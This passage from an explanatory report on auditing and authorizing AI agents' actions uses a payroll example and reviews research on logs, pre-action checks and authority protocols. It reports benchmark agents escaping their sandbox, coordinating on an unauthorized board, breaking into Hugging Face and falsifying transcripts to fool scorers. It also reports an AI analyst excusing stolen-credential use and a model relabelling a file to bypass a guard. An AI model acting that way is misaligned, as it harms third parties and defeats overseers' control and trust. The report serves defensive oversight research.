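If the file server's log contains the full arguments of each change, an auditor can partly close the gap by computing their fingerprint and comparing it with h_q. For req-8802, the new bank account would make the fingerprints differ. The comparison works only if both systems encode requests identically, and the result is only as reliable as the log.

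The prototype ties a proof to the agent's key and to a plan of action, but leaves out the circumstances and policy version that the design includes. Over 20 runs, producing a proof took an average of 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309, including program startup each time. If that is too slow for every tool call, a company could use one proof for a whole plan, but the auditor would then have more steps to compare with what the agent was allowed to do.

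### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test its models' hacking skills. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators had far more records than most auditors will get, but they still could not answer every question.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 draws on security alerts, records from its research systems, files the agents had left on an outside storage account, and the models' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff worked at OpenAI's premises for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1.2 million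 entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

Hugging Face and OpenAI did not at first know that they were investigating the same event. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's responders investigated a separate alert on 19 July and, the next day, found Hugging Face credentials among the files on the outside account. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, in which it had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. In effect, the two companies matched their logs in both directions, using credentials and account names because they had no shared correlation identifier.

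OpenAI (2026) also said in its public notice of the incident that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to check its account of what the models did in both networks.

METR found from these records that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. It could also work out who had started the main board, who assigned work to others, and when the agents turned their attention to Hugging Face. Many of the workloads involved had originally shared one credential for OpenAI's package server, so that credential could not have identified an individual agent. The names agents gave themselves on the board were often more useful for telling agents apart.

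### What stayed uncertain

Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one test, a command that should have printed one word appeared with another word as its output. METR noticed only small cases but could not rule out larger ones that were harder to spot. A Merkle tree over these transcripts would not have helped, since it would have preserved the false entries.

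OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. These statements conflict unless they refer to different logs. An auditor in the same position would need to know which system wrote each log.

METR's datasets lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and a reset of an agent's environment could erase recent events from its transcript. Many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. OpenAI set the date range, so METR did not examine the agents' earlier behaviour in training or what they did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

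Nobody could read all the transcripts, so the investigators relied heavily on AI models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, to search and classify them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and its search for altered transcripts missed a case the investigators already knew about. The estimated share of agents interested in tampering was at least 20% under a narrow definition and about 50% under a looser one that also counted other ways of interfering with the scorer.

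Semafor reports that one AI analyst failed to clearly flag an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second analyst then suggested that even the first had overstated the problem, partly because the agent had "approval from the board". The board was the agents' own message board, which had no authority to approve anything.

Early records did not prevent the break-in either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. According to OpenAI's report, an alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

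### Written reasoning as a record of motive

In their reports, OpenAI and METR give different reasons for the attack. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) gave a similar account in July, after Hugging Face had published its forensic findings. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that many were already confident their tasks were impossible.

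Much of what the agents did fits either explanation. For example, an agent that downloads private benchmark data may be looking for answers or for clues about scoring, and the server log looks the same either way. METR's account is probably better supported on this point because it draws on the agents' messages and reasoning over several days, though its accuracy depends on how well the AI tools summarised them.

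The reasoning a model writes before it acts, often called a chain of thought, can be very informative. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and METR found that they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning even while trying to falsify their recorded actions. One agent guessed that its thoughts might not be logged. That makes the reasoning more believable in this case, but an agent that expects an auditor to read it might write something different.

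The text may also leave out something that influenced the model, and it can be hard to interpret. METR marked passages whose meaning it could not determine. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández note a related limit of their proofs, which show what an agent requested but not how it came to request it.

Evidence outside the text can help establish motive. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This supports the idea that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, whatever they wrote about it. But agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the board, so some of the effect may come from the extra time that hard tasks take.

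The most direct test would be to rerun the model without the suspected cause. METR could not do this for the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

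### The cost of keeping everything

A log with full arguments duplicates the payroll data, and transcripts may also contain passwords that a tool returned by mistake or employees' complaints. To limit the risk, the shared log can hold only fingerprints of the arguments, with the arguments themselves kept in a store that fewer people can read. A plain fingerprint of "14 hours" hides very little, because anyone can compute the fingerprint of every plausible number and compare. The software should therefore add a long random value to the arguments before computing each fingerprint, and store that value with them.

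Logs that nobody can edit also conflict with people's legal right to have personal data erased. Zhang suggests encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and building the Merkle tree over the encrypted text. Destroying a person's key then makes their entries unreadable but leaves every proof valid, so an auditor can still confirm that an entry existed, but not what the agent did. PunkGo doesn't encrypt entries this way yet, and Zhang leaves open how the right to erasure fits with laws that require logging.

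Reading the logs may cost more than storing them. METR estimates that its six days of work used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI provided for free. A payroll audit would be far smaller, but good identifiers would still save money because ordinary software could match most entries and people would only have to examine the exceptions.

Companies also have to decide how long to keep each record. Zhang cites a six-month minimum in Article 19 of the EU AI Act for the logs of high-risk systems. A company could delete bulky transcripts and sensitive arguments first, and keep approvals and changes to access lists for as long as any permission that depends on them remains in effect.

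## Checking an action's history before allowing it

By the time an auditor finds the unexplained 30-hour overtime figure for E-412, the company may already have paid it. The file server could have used much of the same evidence before accepting the change. It could have looked up which corrections approval A-2207 covered and refused any others.

A history-sensitive check can allow one request and refuse an identical one because their histories differ. Gallo's result implies that, to do this, the check must read something that differs between the two histories.

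### The general form of the check

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write each policy as a function:

π(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent, with registered details such as its owner and purpose.
- Pᵢ = (s₁, …, sᵢ) is the path, meaning the steps so far, each with a type, an input and an output.
- s* is the proposed step, which has a type and an input but no output yet.
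- Σ is a set of shared records about all the company's agents.

The function returns the probability that taking step s* would break the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the result. Kaptein and colleagues combine the probabilities for several policies, π₁, π₂ and so on, into one score, v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. A decision rule then uses v to allow the step, refuse it or ask a person.

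Suppose the payroll agent has read a salary file with a sensitivity of 6 out of 10 and now proposes an email to an outside accountant. One example policy divides the highest sensitivity so far by the maximum, which gives 0.6. Another rises with the number of steps and gives 0.2 after 20 of a permitted 100. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.68. A company that allows scores below 0.3 and refuses those above 0.9 would ask a person. If the agent had not read any sensitive data, the same email would score 0.2, and the agent could send it.

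These scores are only rough guides. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies fail independently, so it would count the same risk twice if two policies both reacted to the salary file. A sensitivity of 6 out of 10 also doesn't mean that 60% of such emails break the rules. Kaptein and colleagues list calibration among the open problems. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

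An ordinary access check is a special case of this function:

π_access = 0 if the type of s* is in Allowed(A), and 1 otherwise.

The right-hand side does not use the path, the step's input or the shared records. Such a check therefore treats the email to the accountant the same way whether or not the agent has read the salary file. To block the email when the agent has read the file, the company would have to block all of the agent's emails.

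The shared records matter when no single agent's path contains the violation. In one of their examples, a bank separates its trading agent from an advisory agent that may read about pending deals. If the advisory agent reads about a deal and then gives the trading agent a task, each agent may stay within its own permissions. The check can stop the hand-over only if a shared record shows that the advisory agent has seen restricted data.

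The software can keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading all of it at every step. The summary might record the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether a person has approved anything. But a summary can leave out too much. The example approval policy blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears earlier in the path, and as written, any approval satisfies it. After Alvarez approved email tx-19, the agent could have sent a different file to a press address and passed the check. The summary should therefore also record the recipient and attachment that each approval covers.

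Steps that are each harmless can also exceed a grant when combined. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes an agent that adds a permitted software component and then makes a permitted settings change, which together open a network connection outside the grant. The proposed remedy is to check each change against those anticipated in the grant, and separately to check the agent's total authority against a fixed ceiling. An unanticipated change suspends the grant even if the agent stays below the ceiling.

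### Identical actions in the matched-pair study

*Same Action, Different Justification*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, compares pairs of runs that end in the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and parameters. Only one run in each pair reached that action by an authorized path. A check separates a pair if it allows the authorized run and refuses the other.

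The benchmark has five families of pairs. The payroll versions below are illustrations, not cases from the study. The judges were language models that saw the input and the proposed action but not the path between them.

| Pair family | A payroll version | Judges' results |
|---|---|---|
| Visible intent (two families) | The manager asked for the correction, or asked only for a summary | Separated the pairs |
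| Ambiguous intent | The manager wrote "sort out the overtime" after agreeing the figures, or before | Varied by model |
| Delegated scope | The agent that passed on the job had write access to give, or only read access | Near zero |
| Chain verifiability | Records link every step to the manager, or one link is missing | Near zero, mostly because the judges allowed too much |

Keyword filters could not separate any of the pairs because the actions were identical. The study's own gate, Causal-Chain Authorization (CCA), separated all five families with a median delay of 0.1 milliseconds. It received trusted metadata about the request's origin, the delegated scope and the coverage of the audit records, and checked whether the action matched the user's stated intent.

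The judges probably failed more because they lacked information than because they reasoned poorly. In the delegated-scope pairs, which resemble H3, a judge that cannot see what the previous agent was allowed to pass on can only guess. Three stronger judges also failed on chain verifiability, though the researchers ran that test only once. The comparison doesn't show that CCA reasons better than a language model. To test that, the researchers would have to give the judges the same metadata as CCA.

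### Current labels and original rules in the POLIS study

A check can read some of an action's history and still rely on a record that the agent can change. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, a study from the POLIS research programme. In the study, a planning agent working for an organisation called Alpha holds a restricted file. It can complete its task through a specialist at Alpha or one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only after approval or an authorized removal of sensitive content.

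The system stores the original rule and a current policy label, which normally agree. In one group of scenarios, an ordinary transformation such as relabelling the file can make the label permissive even though the original rule still forbids the transfer. A "local" guard reads the label, while a "provenance" guard reads the original rule and any later event that legitimately changed it.

The local guard let through violations in 22 of 96 episodes, and the provenance guard let through none. The violations were very unevenly spread across the models:

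| Planning model | Episodes with a violation under the local guard |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18 of 24 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0 of 24 |

The 22.9% average is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent. DeepSeek's result also depended on incentives. The model broke the rule in every episode in which the internal route paid less than Beta's, and in none when they paid the same. In one typical run, it recognised that the current policy blocked the more valuable route, then relabelled the file and sent the work to Beta.

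In a smaller follow-up on high-conflict cases, violation rates under the local guard were 25.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16.7% for Qwen3 235B. A company that tested the local guard only with GPT-4.1 Mini might conclude that it was safe and discover violations only after switching models.

The provenance guard's perfect score was almost certain in advance, because the same original rule determined both what it blocked and what the study counted as a violation. The agent's behavior after a refusal is more informative. Across all scenarios in the main study, the guard blocked at least one attempt in 51 of 384 episodes, and the agent later finished the task safely in 44 of those 51. The guard returned control to the agent after each refusal, so the agent could choose a permitted route.

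Agents given a detailed written instruction also committed no violations in 384 episodes, and they did not attempt any. The instruction included an explanation that relabelling or summarising a file does not remove a restriction. The local guard's instructions lacked this explanation, so the study can't show whether code or instructions work better in general. Abdullah X calculates that the true violation rate under the detailed instruction could still be nearly 1%. A company would have good reason to use both code and instructions, since an instruction works only if the model follows it.

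### Trusted histories and untrustworthy content

In both experiments, the successful check used a reliable history. In a real company, the check might instead read the agent's own memory, which can contain permissions that nobody granted. It would then treat those permissions as valid. The check needs the same independent records that an auditor would use, but it needs them before the action, when some may not have arrived.

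The POLIS tasks were also highly structured. Agents had a small set of actions and at most six turns, and the software defined exactly which operations changed the file's status. It is less clear whether a payroll summary without names still counts as restricted, since a reader may recognise someone from a job title. A person would have to write a rule for that before any guard could apply it. The local guard's instructions to the agents specified which policy state it read, which may have made the weakness easier to find.

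Content can also be untrustworthy even when it arrives by an authorized path. Suppose a manager asks the payroll agent to enter an employee's timesheet, and the employee has invented ten hours. The records correctly link the manager's request to the agent's edit, so a gate that checks the path would allow the edit. *Same Action, Different Justification* acknowledges this limit and says CCA does not reason over conditional evidence. An instruction such as "enter the hours if her supervisor has confirmed them" would probably need a separate check.

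No check can stop an action that bypasses it. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to run code might call a tool directly, and they assume, but do not prove, that the system intercepts every action. If an outside company runs the agent and provides only logs, its customers may only be able to check actions afterwards.

### Changes between the check and the action

A manager might withdraw an approval in the few seconds after a gate has read it. The threat model from the Decentralized Identity Foundation treats this as a form of a well-known software flaw in which a program checks a condition but acts after it has changed. It calls cases like H2 "ghost execution".

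Some changes do not lead anyone to withdraw the agent's authority. If the manager becomes seriously ill, she may be unable to cancel or redirect the agent's work, and perhaps nobody will tell the authorization server. The draft therefore calls for a separate signal that shows whether the person responsible for a delegation can still control it. It does not clearly explain how software could measure this reliably, especially when someone's capacity declines gradually.

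The draft recommends that a system refuse an action by default when it cannot complete a check. Emergency access may justify an exception, but the company should design and justify that exception in advance. If a payroll server accepted every edit whenever the approval system was offline, an attacker would have a reason to take the approval system offline.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 fixed security advisories from three deployed agent products. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other twelve, those facts had not changed, but the approval did not cover what the software did. Faster revocation would not have fixed those twelve, because the software also needed to compare the approval with the exact effect.

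Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making a change check the agent's authority at that moment. The service must find a single justification that meets every condition: a live grant, current facts, finished prerequisites, a match to the exact effect and a permitted path. If it checked each condition separately, it could wrongly combine parts of different approvals. For example, the payroll agent might have a withdrawn approval for E-412's new hours and a live approval for a different employee. The service could then take the matching hours from the first and the live status from the second. The design also makes the final check and the change a single indivisible operation.

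In a test of five models, timely notice that authority had changed prevented nearly all unauthorized effects for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer for Qwen and Gemma. Without notice, all five mostly completed their tasks with unauthorized effects, even when they could have found the change by reading a record. Relying on an agent to check for changes before it acts is therefore risky.

### Three proposals for renewing authority at execution

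*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes deriving a temporary credential from a recorded justification for each high-stakes action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes adjusting an agent's authority as the evidence for its safe operation changes. The Authority Protocol, described in *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), ties permission to the exact details of one transaction.

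| | Proof-derived authorization | Assurance-conditioned authorization | Authority Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Proposed change, current context, policy | Evidence, operating conditions, policy, authority ceiling | Authority record, evidence, policy, exact transaction, available budget |
| Decision rule | Enough evaluators approve, and none with a veto rejects | The action fits the authority that current evidence supports | The company's rules permit this transaction, and a matching single-use credential is valid |
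| Must be trusted | Evaluators' inputs, credential broker, evidence store | Evidence sources, list of dependencies, final enforcement point | Authority records, rules engine, payment adapter |
| Tests | 10,000 synthetic requests | Scenarios in one simulated trading system | Illustrative scenarios, no experimental evaluation |

#### Proof-derived authorization

In this design, the agent proposes a change but has no standing credential to make it. Software gathers the relevant facts and policies and produces a "Justification Proof", a structured record of the change, the context, the policy basis, the risk and the maximum authority an approval could grant. Despite its name, the record isn't a mathematical proof that the action is right.

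Several evaluators then examine the same record. With k as the number of approvals needed and r as the number of rejections that blocks an action, the rule is:

- Reject if an evaluator with a veto rejects, or if at least r evaluators reject.
- Approve if neither of those conditions holds and at least k evaluators approve.
- Otherwise, escalate the decision.

The prototype used seven evaluators of five types. A low-risk change needed three approvals from at least two types of evaluator, and a high-risk change needed four approvals from at least three types. After approval, a broker issued a credential limited to the approved action, resource and period.

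He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests to change cloud systems, of which 2,400 were unsafe. The prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400, while a simpler policy check let 336 through. The median decision took 52.6 milliseconds, and 1% took longer than 171.3 milliseconds. They also removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. With a single evaluator, 61 of 200 cases with malformed evaluator output would have gone ahead. Without the temporary credentials, all 300 attempts to go beyond an approved action would have been possible.

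The test cases had known failures and explicit policies, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software followed its rules. The evaluators may also share a mistake. Seven evaluators that read the same outdated payroll database provide much less protection than seven independent ones. The reported metrics don't include how many of the 7,600 legitimate requests the system refused, which a company would want to know before using it.

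#### Assurance-conditioned authorization

Shajari distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to the present situation. A test report on a trading agent may be genuine and unexpired, but if the tests covered only calm markets, it provides little evidence of how the agent would behave in a crash. The system counts evidence only if it is both valid and applicable. It then determines which claims about the agent the evidence supports, and applies a policy to turn those claims into specific permissions and limits. The limits can never exceed a ceiling set by the principal.

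Each change in the agent's authority gives it a new version number, called an epoch. Suppose the agent queues a trade under epoch 41. Before the trade goes out, market conditions change and the system lowers the agent's trading limit, which changes the epoch to 42. The final enforcement point rejects the queued trade because it was approved under epoch 41. If the company still wants the trade, the agent must get a new authorization under the lower limit.

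This could catch changes that a record of grants would miss, since nobody withdrew the agent's permission or edited the policy. It works only if the company has listed the conditions behind each piece of evidence. If nobody recorded that the tests assumed a calm market, the crash would not trigger a review. The enforcement point must also control the final effect, because a check at the entrance to the queue would not stop a trade already waiting inside it.

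Shajari tested the design with scenarios run at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker. The scenarios covered shrinking authority, restored authority and the rejection of outdated actions. The tests provide some evidence that the software works in that setting, but none about payroll, and Shajari does not claim that the approach prevents harmful behaviour across different fields.

#### The Authority Protocol

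The Authority Protocol is mainly for payments and comes from the company ChainIT, whose executives wrote the paper. A versioned authority record lists who may act, for what purpose, within what limits and during what period. Before a payment, software checks this record, the supporting evidence and the company's policy. The company decides which results lead to approval, refusal, extra controls or human review.

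The software also computes a fingerprint of the transaction's details, including the recipient, destination, amount and currency. An approval applies only to that fingerprint, so the approval can't be used if the destination account changes.

The system next reserves the money. If two helpers each ask to spend $700 from a $1,000 budget, both requests might pass a check that only reads the balance. Reserving the first $700 before considering the other request prevents this. The system then issues a short-lived, single-use credential, which the payment adapter (the software that submits the payment) uses up as the payment goes through.

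Riskier actions require fresher records. A low-risk payment may rely on a recently saved status, while a high-risk one may need a live query. Agents can act without human approval within their delegated limits, but a new recipient or a higher amount requires someone with independent authority to approve the exact transaction.

Blackburn and colleagues give a detailed specification, but the protocol's safety depends on every payment going through an adapter that enforces it. An agent with the ordinary bank password could bypass all of these controls. Someone also has to keep the authority record current. If a manager has left payroll and the record still lists her, the software may follow its rules correctly and still approve a payment she no longer has the right to authorize.

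### Choosing between a prior check and a later audit

Checking beforehand is most justified when nobody can undo the action. Course slides from UT Austin recommend notifying people about reversible shared changes, such as a draft edit to code. For actions with external, consequential effects, such as sending emails, they recommend human approval of the exact action. For destructive actions, such as deleting data, they recommend two people or an emergency procedure.

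Whether an action can be reversed depends on its effect, not on the name of the tool. An agent can undo an edit to an overtime figure before payday, but recovering an overpayment afterwards may be difficult. Reading a salary file leaves the file unchanged, but if the agent runs on another company's servers, the read may disclose private data that nobody can take back.

Delay matters more for frequent actions. Fifty milliseconds is trivial before a bank transfer, but an agent that reads 2,000 timesheets one at a time would wait an extra 105 seconds at the median speed of He and Yu's system. They advise against using it for routine reads. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* makes a similar point about Cedar, a language for access policies. Systems of this kind evaluate policy during every request, so a slow or broken policy service can hold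 up all the agent's work.

A company can compare these costs with a rough calculation. Let p be the share of actions that are improper and that the check would stop, and L the loss it would avoid compared with finding the problem later. Let f be the share of proper actions it would wrongly refuse, W the cost of each wrong refusal, and d the cost of delay and running the check, per action. Checking beforehand is worthwhile on average if:

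pL > (1 − p)fW + d

Suppose one payroll edit in 1,000 is improper. The check catches all of these but wrongly refuses 2% of proper edits at a cost of $10 each, or about $0.20 per edit overall. If the improper edits are wrong overtime figures that staff can reverse for $20 each, preventing them saves only $0.02 per edit on average, and a later audit is cheaper. If they are changed bank accounts that would each permanently lose $4,000, prevention saves $4.00 per edit on average and easily justifies the check, as long as d is small. These numbers are invented, and an average may be a poor guide when one mistake could ruin someone or close the company.

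The payroll company could use different checks for different actions:

| Action | Before it happens | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read timesheets on the company's own system | Ordinary access check | Look for unusual patterns |
| Correct overtime before payday | Automatic check that the approval is current and covers the change | Compare the logs before paying |
| Change an employee's bank account | Full history check and a person's approval of the exact account | Confirm the change with the employee |
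| Delete payroll records | Approval from two people | Confirm what was deleted and who approved it |

Asking people to approve only the rarer actions avoids tiring them. A refusal should include a permitted next step where possible, such as requesting approval. Many blocked agents in the POLIS study finished their work another way.

A company that checks actions beforehand still needs an audit, because the check may use a bad policy or a false record. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control layer for agents, argues that ordinary execution logs are not enough to reconstruct why a system allowed an action. The check should therefore save the records it read, the policy version and its decision, including any refusal. In He and Yu's test, such records let auditors reconstruct 99.9% of the decisions, compared with 23.0% from standard cloud logs. With these records, the payroll auditor could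 see that the server accepted E-412's new hours because it read an outdated approval, and the company could fix the check before the next payday.
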